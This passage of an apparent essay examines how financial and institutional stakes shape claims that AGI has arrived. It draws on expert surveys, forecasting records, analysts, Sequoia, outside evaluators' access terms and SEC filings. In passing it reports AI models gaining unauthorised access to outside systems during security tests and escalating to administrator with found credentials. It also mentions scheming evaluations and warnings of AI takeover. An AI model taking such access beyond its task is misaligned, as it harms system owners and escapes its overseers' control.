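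In LEAP's first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and these were rarely statistically significant. The panel differed more from the heads of the leading labs, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Most of the panel expected slower progress. This gap would fit MacKenzie's certainty trough if the engineers at those labs were also less confident than their bosses, but the panel had few of them. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts who completed the first three surveys worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

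In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics and 19% from corporate research. It found that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This total doesn't show how corporate researchers answered, though people often cite it as evidence that researchers reject the labs' optimism. The remaining 24% is larger than the entire corporate group, so nearly every corporate researcher could have disagreed with the majority. The question was also about only one method, and someone could expect AGI soon while thinking it will take new ideas. Academics also disagree among themselves, as the four who announced human-level AI in Nature showed.

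The largest survey does compare academia with industry. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad, both groups gave a median of 5%. The researchers also asked people to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers:

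| Median probability | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

People in industry were a little more hopeful but no less worried. If owning a stake made researchers play down the dangers of AI, people in industry would probably have been less worried. But "industry" covered any company, including many with no plan to build AGI, and far fewer AI employees were rich in 2023 than are now.

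Other differences were larger. People who had studied for their first degree in Asia expected AI to be able to outperform humans at every task 11 years sooner than everyone else did. The wording of the question mattered even more. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year when such AI would have a 50% chance of existing, and their answers averaged 17 years away. They asked others for the probability by set dates, and those answers implied 34 years. Because rewording a question can double the answer, a gap of a few points between employers is hard to interpret.

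### Three explanations for a gap

If a better survey found that staff at the leading labs were much more likely than academics to say that AGI had arrived, the gap could come from early access to new models, differences in who joins a lab, or motivated reasoning.

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that those least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety. Only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain power and resources. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn the arguments, and the two explanations are hard to separate even when money isn't involved. Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern and warned that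 it could have either cause.

Psychologists can separate these explanations in a laboratory by deciding who gets a stake. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same documents from a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a judge had awarded and could earn a small bonus for accuracy.

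When students learned their role before reading the documents, the motorcyclists' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the drivers', and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. When students learned their role only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% of the pairs failed to settle. The students had the same information and the researchers assigned their roles at random, so neither better information nor selection can explain the difference. The students were also paid to be accurate, which suggests that the role changed what they believed as well as what they said.

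AI employees resemble the students who knew their roles before they read the case, because they join the company and receive their shares before they see its next model. The experiment shows that a stake can change how people read evidence, but not how much this happens at OpenAI. The students spent an afternoon on a case they knew nothing about. Engineers have years of experience and see their models fail every day, but they also have far more money at stake.

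To find out, researchers could survey people finishing doctorates in AI before they apply for jobs, then ask the same questions every few months afterwards. They would need to state one definition of AGI and name particular models. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the gap between people who join a lab and those who don't:

| Explanation | Before joining | After joining | Once outsiders can use the same model |
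|---|---|---|---|
| Better information | No gap | Gap appears | Gap closes as outsiders come round |
| Selection | Gap already exists | Little change | Little change |
| Motivated reasoning | No gap | Gap appears and grows with the stake | Gap remains |

All of these could be happening at once, so it would be useful to measure how much of the gap appears at each stage. People who turned down an offer from a lab would make a particularly good comparison group, since the lab thought equally well of them. Even then, new staff acquire colleagues and habits as well as shares, so their views might change for reasons other than money.

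OpenAI's rule that employees must hold shares for two years before selling them offers a way to isolate the effect of money on judgments about AGI. In October 2025, an engineer who had received shares 25 months earlier could sell them, possibly for millions of dollars, while one who had received them 23 months earlier could not. Both would have seen the same models and worked with the same people. If the engineers who had to keep all their shares were noticeably surer that OpenAI was close to AGI, motivated reasoning would be the most likely explanation. OpenAI would have to let researchers question its employees, and there may be too few near the cut-off for a clear answer.

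### Who has forecast AI progress better

Forecasting records can show whether people with a stake are more or less accurate, but not why. In 2025 the median expert on LEAP gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%. OpenAI revealed in September 2026 that an unreleased model had solved one of the problems, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November.

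Such an early result doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong, since 2026 is before 2040. But it does favour the more bullish experts. As a rough guide, suppose that an expert thought a solution was equally likely in any year, given that none had come before. From mid-2025 to the end of 2040 is 15.5 years, of which 1.5 had passed by the end of 2026. A forecast of 60% by 2040 then implies this chance of success by the end of 2026:

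1 − (1 − 0.60)^(1.5 ÷ 15.5) ≈ 8.5%

The same calculation gives about 15% for an expert who said 81% and about 3.5% for one who said 30%, so the early result was roughly four times as likely on the more bullish view. This is a good reason to trust the bullish experts somewhat more on similar questions, but the result is only one kind of achievement in one field. Many of the experts probably expected progress to speed up over time, so they would have given a success in 2026 a lower chance than calculated here.

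The result shows little about the effect of having a stake, because LEAP's industry experts and academics generally gave similar forecasts. But it adds to Todd's evidence that people can underestimate AI without a motive to do so. The conference authors whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 underestimated AI even more. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem of this kind, although their question was harder because the AI had to solve it without further human input.

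Other forecasts also underestimated AI. The median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts predicted a score of 90% or more. The question covered the benchmark's three easier tiers, and Astra has since scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, which the question left out.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the panel's late 2025 forecasts of the best score on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the post pointed out that the jump was smaller than it looked, because 33% meant solving five of 15 problems and earlier models had already solved three between them. Still, the experts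 had expected reaching 33% to take five years. The institute had earlier found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

AI company leaders did better over the period that Todd studied, when they were only slightly too optimistic. They may have known more, but an executive who always predicts rapid progress, for whatever reason, will look right whenever progress is rapid. To distinguish judgement from salesmanship, researchers would need to score the same people on questions where AI progressed more slowly than expected as well as more quickly, and include executives' forgotten predictions.

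### The funding effect and industry ties

Medicine has the best evidence that money affects what researchers conclude. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less often with their own results.

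The sponsored studies were no worse on the usual checks of quality, and they more often had satisfactory blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. So the effect probably doesn't come from sloppy work. A company can instead compare its drug with a weak alternative, measure the outcomes most likely to improve, or leave a disappointing study unpublished. Part of the difference may be innocent, since companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work.

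AI companies make similar choices when they test their own models, as OpenAI did when it picked Astra's harness and reasoning effort. But the percentages from medicine don't apply to AI. A drug trial usually measures something that everyone agrees matters, such as whether patients survive, and there is no agreed equivalent for AGI. The review also compared published studies, not the private opinions of the scientists who ran them.

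Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the surveys of AI experts by Karger and colleagues and Grace and colleagues, and helped pay for LEAP. It also funds much work on the dangers of advanced AI, so it has an interest in people taking those dangers seriously. The median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction suits that interest better than LEAP's finding that most experts expect slower progress than lab leaders do. Nothing suggests that the funder influenced either result, but readers who discount a company's research because of who paid for it should treat these studies the same way.

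Bosten and Kleinberg found that 27.65% of language-technology papers had company authors. Funding may have influenced these papers' conclusions, but the figure does not show that it did. Suppose half of the papers without company authors reached conclusions favourable to AI, and company authors raised that rate by 34%, as sponsors did in medicine. Then 67% of the company papers would be favourable, but the share for the whole field would rise only from 50% to about 55%.

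That average would understate the problem for arrival claims, which rely on a few documents about the newest models. The companies that built the models write most of those documents, so nearly all of that evidence could be biased by the companies' stake in the outcome. To test for bias, researchers could remove names and affiliations from a sample of papers and ask independent readers whether each conclusion goes further than the results support. If company papers overreached more often than other papers on the same topics, that would be evidence of a funding effect in AI as well.

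## What analysts, investors and outside evaluators gain

Someone pays each of the analysts, investors and testing organisations that give opinions on how far AI has come, and they may earn more from one verdict than from another even if they own no shares in OpenAI. The public often treats them as impartial, and people who distrust a company's account of its own model can turn to them instead.

### Forrester's verdict and Gartner's tool

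Businesses pay Forrester to tell them which technologies to plan for. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that pursues goals by itself in more than one domain and can teach itself skills, work with people and other machines, and make its own software tools. Forrester's *Are We Ready To Talk AGI Yet?*, the post that announced this research, divides AGI into four stages. Competent AGI, which Forrester expected to arrive between 2026 and 2030, works in one domain under supervision. Independent AGI handles related domains with little oversight. Strategic AGI runs long projects across several domains and might found a business. Forrester advised clients not to focus on the last stage, superintelligence, because nobody can predict its effects.

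In September 2026 Forrester graded Astra on the three abilities in its definition and declared that AGI was here but "barely competent". Astra did best on tool-building. It wrote its own Python libraries during the ARC-AGI-3 games, whereas the first stage requires only that a system combine existing tools. Forrester thought Astra only just passed on self-learning, because it kept nothing it learned after a session ended and needed OpenAI's harness. That was a little harsh, since Astra scored 62.7% without the harness. Forrester called collaboration "the thin leg". Its criteria require only that a system clarify goals by discussing them with the user, which Forrester said today's models already do, though unreliably.

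Forrester deserves credit for writing its criteria in advance, but they are lax. Its definition requires AGI to act across domains, yet a system can reach the first stage by working in just one. The first stage also requires a system to carry out interrelated tasks over several days. Forrester repeated this requirement in September but didn't grade Astra on it. That requirement would have been the most useful to check, because it comes closest to doing a job. Forrester's evidence for both tool-building and self-learning comes from one set of puzzle games, and ARC Prize, which made the games, declined to call Astra AGI based on those games.

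Forrester says independent critics' biggest mistake is to keep moving the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. This is a fair complaint about Marcus's ten-task list, but not about the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. Critics who never accepted Forrester's low bar also haven't changed their definition by declining to use it.

Forrester also had something to sell, since clients could read the full report and book a guidance session. It urged readers to write "competent AGI" on the whiteboard in place of "frontier model" and ask whether this changed their next planning meeting. But Astra can do the same things under either name, so a business that plans around what the model can do has no reason to change its plans because of the label. Forrester wrote that the first stage had come a year earlier than anybody thought "remotely possible", although its own forecast range began in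 2026.

Forrester's verdict of "barely competent" is convenient for an adviser because it is dramatic enough to justify a meeting but modest enough to remain credible if Astra makes another silly mistake. That doesn't show that Forrester chose it for this reason. In 2025, when a bold claim could also have won it attention, Forrester criticised software vendors for talking as if AGI had already arrived.

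*The AGI Claims Navigator* (2025), a tool from the rival research firm Gartner, rates the credibility of competing claims about AGI, gives a range of confidence and matches each range with planning actions. A company can use it without deciding whether AGI has arrived, which is sensible when people disagree about the definition. But such a tool is most valuable while claims conflict, so Gartner profits from continued uncertainty much as Forrester profits from a verdict.

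Gartner says it produces its research "without input or influence from any third party". Outsiders can't easily check this claim for its AGI research, because Gartner publishes only a summary of the tool and sells the rest. Clients can stop paying an analyst firm that gives bad advice, but without an agreed definition of AGI, they may never find out whether the advice was bad. Forrester's public criteria are a better safeguard, since anyone can use them to argue that Forrester graded Astra too generously.

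### Share analysts and the banks that employ them

A sell-side analyst publishes opinions on shares for a bank or broker. Investors pay for this research, often through trading fees, but the bank may earn far more by managing a company's share sale. Companies prefer to hire a bank whose analyst views them favorably, so a negative report can cost the analyst's employer a large fee.

*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) measured the effect for 391 companies that went public in the United States in 1990 and 1991. It compared analysts at each company's lead underwriter, the bank that ran the share sale, with analysts at other firms. The underwriters' analysts issued 50% more "buy" recommendations. Investors discounted these recommendations, but not enough. A share rose by an average of 2.7% when an underwriter's analyst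 recommended it and 4.4% when another analyst did, and the shares that underwriters' analysts recommended also did worse afterwards.

An underwriter knows its client unusually well, so its recommendations should have been better than other people's if knowledge were all that mattered. Most of the banks also did better when they recommended companies that weren't their clients, so they hadn't simply hired worse analysts. Selection is harder to rule out. A company may have picked the bank that was most sincerely enthusiastic about it, and that bank would have been the most likely to be disappointed.

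In 2002, New York's attorney general published emails in which analysts at Merrill Lynch privately ridiculed internet shares they were recommending to the public. The following year, ten large firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that their banking business had tainted their research. Nobody has comparable evidence of insincerity about AGI.

FINRA, the body that regulates American brokers, now limits these conflicts through its Rule 2241. Bankers may not supervise analysts or set their pay, and analysts may not help the bank pitch for business. Reports must disclose banking relationships. After a large company goes public, its underwriters' analysts must wait at least ten days before publishing research on it. A separate rule, Regulation AC, requires analysts to certify that a report reflects their personal views. That deters lying, but an analyst whose views have shifted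 to favour the bank can still sign honestly.

The rules will matter more for AI once OpenAI sells shares to the public, because the banks that run the sale will employ analysts who rate the shares. Two stock analysts, Ben Reitzes and Gil Luria, discussed AGI with Huang or the press around Astra's launch. Neither said in those remarks that AGI had arrived. Reitzes works for Melius Research, which sells research and doesn't manage share sales. Luria works for D.A. Davidson, which does have an investment bank.

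A "buy" rating, even a biased one, is a claim about a company's shares, not about whether AGI has arrived. An analyst could think that OpenAI will make large profits from software that falls well short of AGI, or that it has built AGI but competitors will copy it cheaply. Researchers could repeat the 1999 comparison for CoreWeave, which went public in March 2025, but that would show only whether its underwriters were too optimistic about the shares, not whether banking fees affect what analysts believe about AGI.

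### Sequoia's January declaration

More than seven months before Astra came out, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang (2026), partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, announced in *2026: This is AGI* that "AGI is here, now". They recall asking some leading researchers how they defined AGI and being told that each had their own definition but would know it when they saw it. Grady and Huang conclude that the definition is elusive but "the reality is not". They give coding agents as the first example, and describe agents that can work on long tasks as "functionally AGI".

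Sequoia had owned shares in OpenAI since 2021 and had also backed Harvey, which sells AI to law firms. Both companies would be worth more if customers believed that AI agents could do the work of professionals. In January 2026, Sequoia's home page promoted the essay, a podcast with Harvey's Winston Weinberg, and a video called *The Coming ASI Era*, about artificial superintelligence, the stage after AGI.

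A venture firm also has to persuade founders to take its money. The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders* describes how Sequoia declined to invest in the chip start-up Etched in 2023, when its founders were students living in a dorm room. When Etched later raised more money, Sequoia mounted a "charm offensive" in which Grady, Sonya Huang and a former leader of the firm flew with one of the founders. Grady and Huang open their essay by telling readers that their dreams for 2030 have just become possible for 2026, which will probably make ambitious founders think well of Sequoia.

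In April, Grady gave founders more practical advice at an event with more than 150 founders and researchers, including Brockman. According to Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), he told those building on the labs' models to exploit the gap between what the models can do and what large companies use them for. Founders can follow that advice whether or not they call the models AGI.

Unlike an analyst, Sequoia doesn't sell its judgement to the people who read its essays, and most of them know that it invests in AI. It also loses money when it is wrong. That makes its optimism more credible than free enthusiasm, but venture investors can profit while being wrong most of the time. Ignoring fees and delays, an investment that pays back n times the original stake if it succeeds, and nothing if it fails, breaks even when

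probability of success = 1 ÷ n

If success would return 20 times the stake, a 5% chance of success is enough to break even on average. A sensible investor could therefore put a lot of money into companies trying to build AGI while expecting most of them to fail. Sequoia's investments show that it took the possibility of AGI seriously, but they are poor evidence for the essay's much stronger claim that AGI had already arrived.

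### Who pays the evaluators

Outside evaluators rarely say whether AGI has arrived, but they may be able to examine the private models and data on which insiders base some of their claims. METR, a non-profit that tests leading AI models, has done this for several companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

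METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies let it use their models for free (METR, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). It also refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies. Its funding comes mainly from foundations and wealthy donors, and METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026.

Donors create incentives too. METR raised that money partly to track AI that improves itself, and it would be harder to raise if AI looked weak. Epoch AI, which makes the FrontierMath benchmark, would also find it harder to raise money in that case. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a gift of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, which also funded several of the surveys of AI experts. A company wants outsiders to find its models powerful and safe, and a donor worried about AI may expect them to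 be powerful and dangerous, so neither has much reason to hope that an evaluator will find the models overrated. This doesn't mean that METR or Epoch AI exaggerates, but an evaluator's independence from AI companies protects better against false claims of safety than against inflated claims of ability.

### What evaluators may publish

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements the company signed in November 2026 for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside OpenAI. Apollo studies whether models scheme against their developers, Transluce investigates how models behave, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside them. The table compares the terms for Apollo and Transluce with those Anthropic announced for METR.

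| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | One public report, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the company can have removed | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
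| What the evaluator may tell readers | Whether it thinks the redactions are justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

The details about METR come from Anthropic's statement, as reported by Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The details about Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

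Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and office space, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

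METR's agreement with OpenAI lets it set its own priorities while it looks for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire's role is less like an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. Its owners may have expected it to be worth more later, but they have at least shown that they aren't desperate to please OpenAI.

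### What happened when METR reported on Anthropic

METR's first big report after Anthropic announced the new access was about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This bears on AGI more directly than most safety tests do, since many people expect AGI to be able to do AI research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI, with substantial uncertainty.

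Readers can't check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, whereas three weeks earlier it had described only narrow categories. It said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had removed important evidence and list much of what was missing. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

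Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked for the full report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, pointing out that a company can keep trade secrets from competitors without keeping them from Parliament.

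Anthropic had good commercial reasons both to hide the evidence and to welcome the finding. A company improving its models twice as fast appeals to investors, even if its chief executive cites that speed as a reason to slow down. Readers therefore learn less from METR's agreement with Anthropic than they would from a disagreement.

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, and the original review concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. An evaluator that cared only about keeping its access would be very unlikely to publish that conclusion. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later.

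Some critics think METR is still too close to the company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it were held to the legal standards of independence for accountants. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but it still has them.

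Gyges also objects that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. This worry is realistic, since Anthropic reportedly declined in September to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). A bank can't turn away its government examiners, although Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision.

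Access alone isn't enough, either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Hugging Face was in early talks to evaluate Anthropic, so it may gain from a demand for more expert evaluators, but her point about repeatable tests is sound, because a second team can't repeat METR's analysis without the redacted data.

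The restrictions would matter most if a company claimed that a model it hadn't released was AGI. Transluce will have access to at least one unreleased OpenAI model during its pilot. If OpenAI claimed that model was AGI, and Transluce tested it and found the claim badly exaggerated, Transluce could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but couldn't publish the results.

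## How much to discount a claim from an interested speaker

A listener doesn't have to choose between believing Huang and ignoring him. The useful question is how much likelier he would be to announce AGI if it had arrived than if it hadn't. This comparison is the likelihood ratio, and it gives the amount by which a claim should change a listener's mind:

odds after the claim = odds before × (chance of the claim if true ÷ chance of the claim if false)

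The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a listener has settled on a definition of AGI and thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model meets it. The model's seller would announce AGI 90% of the time if the model met the definition and 60% of the time if it didn't. A speaker with the opposite interest, such as a company that loses money once AGI arrives, would announce it 50% of the time if the model met the definition and 5% of the time if it didn't.

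| Speaker | Likelihood ratio | Listener's belief after a claim | Listener's belief if the speaker makes no claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5 | 39% | 10% |
| Speaker with the opposite interest | 50 ÷ 5 = 10 | 81% | 18% |

The seller's announcement raises the probability that AGI has arrived by nine percentage points, compared with 51 for the reluctant speaker's. The seller's silence is more informative than the seller's claim, because someone so keen to announce AGI would rarely stay silent if it had arrived.

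A speaker's interest can make them just as likely to claim that AGI has arrived when it hasn't as when it has, in which case the listener learns nothing from the claim. The interest can't normally turn the claim into evidence against AGI's arrival, because the speaker would have to be more likely to make the claim when it was false than when it was true.

People who disagree about real executives mostly disagree about the 60%, the chance that the seller would claim AGI had arrived when it hadn't. If that chance is 80%, the listener's belief that AGI has arrived should move only to about 33%, and if it is 30%, to 56%. Nobody can measure this rate for Huang, but he said in March 2026, six months before Astra, that AGI was here. Anyone who thinks the models of March fell short should assume that he makes such claims easily. OpenAI's leaders made no such claim when they launched GPT-4 and GPT-5,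 which suggests a lower rate for them, although their contract with Microsoft gave them a reason for restraint.

The calculation also needs a stated definition of AGI. A speaker who gives none can hardly be wrong, so the claim is about as likely whether or not AGI has arrived. If Brockman relied on the same test scores that the listener has already read, his conclusion adds only what he knows beyond those scores.

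### Ten voices with one source

If ten sellers like the hypothetical one reached their verdicts independently, the listener could multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, a total factor of about 58. That would raise the probability from 30% to 96%. But if nine of them were repeating the tenth, the listener could multiply by 1.5 only once, which would raise it to 39%, because the nine would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true.

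Speakers who agree are usually only partly independent of one another. In September, Brockman, Lochmiller and Huang all spoke about one model within a few days. Brockman's company had trained it, Lochmiller's had housed it and Huang's had supplied its chips. Their agreement counts for more than one person's opinion because each could have disagreed, but for less than three independent opinions because they had seen much of the same evidence and had related reasons to like the model. The same goes for commentators who all cite Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

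News coverage is a further reason to discount a claim, because reporters pick out the boldest speaker. If 12 executives each had a 20% chance of falsely announcing AGI, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. A headline that a technology boss has declared AGI is therefore almost no evidence that AGI has arrived, even if each executive is fairly careful.

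### Why costless talk loses detail

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an informed speaker can convey when false claims carry no penalty and the listener knows that the speaker's interests differ from their own. Suppose a model's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Only the company knows the figure, and it wants buyers to believe the figure is 10 points higher. If buyers took its claims literally, it would add 10. Buyers would learn to subtract 10, the company would add more, and buyers could no longer learn anything from the exact figures.

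A less precise claim can still be credible. In the most informative outcome of this example, the company says only whether its model's ability is above or below 30. Buyers then assume the middle of the range, which is 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". A company whose model is at exactly 30 wants buyers to believe 40, which is 25 points from both, so it does equally well with either message. A company prefers to say "below" if its model is below 30 and "above" if it is above 30, so it has no reason to lie.

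If the company wants to exaggerate by only 5 points, it can credibly use three grades instead of two. If it wants to exaggerate by 25 points or more, none of its messages are credible, and buyers should ignore them. Costless talk therefore carries less information as the interests of the company and its buyers diverge.

The claim "AGI is here" is much like the top grade in this example. It may honestly rule out a weak model but still leave open a huge range of stronger ones. The theory assumes that buyers know the size of the bias and that the company loses nothing by misleading them. Neither assumption quite holds for AI companies, which also want people to believe their next announcement.

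*A Model of Expertise* (Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, 2001) shows that, in a model of this kind, a listener gains from hearing two experts in turn if their biases point in opposite directions, but not if they point the same way. Someone who has heard Brockman would therefore learn more from Marcus than from Huang.

### What AI companies tell investors

A claim is more informative when the speaker can be penalized for misleading people. Publicly traded US companies must describe their business and main risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), false or incomplete filings can lead to SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or criminal charges. A claim about AGI in an SEC filing would therefore deserve more weight than the same claim on a podcast.

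Such claims are rare. The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) examined annual reports filed in 2026 by 515 large companies. It found that 437 mentioned AI, but only Meta used AGI-related language, which included "superintelligence". Across all SEC filings since January 2023, it found 29 companies using such language, 21 of which started after June 2025. Fourteen described AGI as an opportunity and six as a risk.

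Most of the 515 companies don't build AI and have no reason to discuss AGI, so their silence isn't good evidence that executives drop their AGI claims when lawyers review their words. Nvidia normally files its annual report in February, before either of Huang's announcements. The reports due in early 2027 will be a better test, because Nvidia will have to decide whether to mention an event its chief executive has announced to millions of people in the description of its business.

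In its filing of 26 October 2026, the first step towards selling shares to the public, Anthropic describes dangers similar to those Dario Amodei has warned about, but without his dates or odds. In September Amodei warned that AI might be only six to 12 months from being able to seize control of the whole internet by directing a swarm of agents (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). He has also put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In the filing, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of systems that could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

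Anthropic also states its hopes in the filing. *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes its promise of an "age of miracles". *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it believes AI will greatly speed up medicine, "potentially curing" cancer and Alzheimer's disease. This language is hardly more cautious than Amodei's 2024 essay, so legal liability has not made Anthropic modest about the future.

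Anthropic was more careful about the present. Turner quotes its statement that it has used Claude to discover a molecular machine that "might have the potential" to become a new tool for biotechnology. Investors could sue if there were no discovery, but Anthropic has promised very little about the discovery's value.

The filing's most relevant statement for AGI is in the section on risks, where Anthropic says that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Daniela Amodei made a bolder claim when she said that Claude's coding matches top engineers', but investors can hold the company to the statement in the filing. That statement is still vague, since "large" could mean many things. Writing code also isn't the same as having broad human-level abilities.

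Readers disagree about how frank Anthropic's S-1 is. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls it "unusually candid" and counts 69,800 words of risk factors, against 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" and mentions existential risk only briefly, so that it will sound like a normal company. Both can be right, because Anthropic warned investors more than other companies do but less than its chief executive does in public.

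### Why warnings are cheap too

Filings have their own bias. In *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*, Wang (2026) compares SpaceX's draft filing with Elon Musk's statements. In January Musk called data centres in space "a no-brainer" and predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two to three years. SpaceX said in the filing that the plan relied on unproven technology and "may not achieve commercial viability".

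This doesn't show that Musk was insincere. Wang explains that risk factors both inform investors and protect companies from lawsuits. A lawyer would include the warning whether the chance of failure was 5% or 95%, so its likelihood ratio is close to one, as is that of an eager seller's boast.

An account of something that has already happened is more informative than a warning about what might happen. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials and changed system settings. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. A company has good reason to disclose such incidents in its filings, because US courts have let investors sue over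 filings that describe a danger as hypothetical when it has already occurred. A federal appeals court allowed such a suit against Facebook in 2023.

Filings can also leave things out. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports a complaint from SOC Investment Group that SpaceX's filing did not mention Musk's statement on social media that his AI company, xAI, was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". In that case, investors could learn more from the post than from the filing. The SEC also does not vouch for what companies write. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that no regulator has passed judgement on the document's accuracy and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

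### What the law punishes

American fraud law also covers interviews and social media posts that could mislead investors. In 2018 the SEC sued Musk for posting that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private, and he and Tesla paid $20 million each to settle. The post made a specific claim about funding, which the SEC could check.

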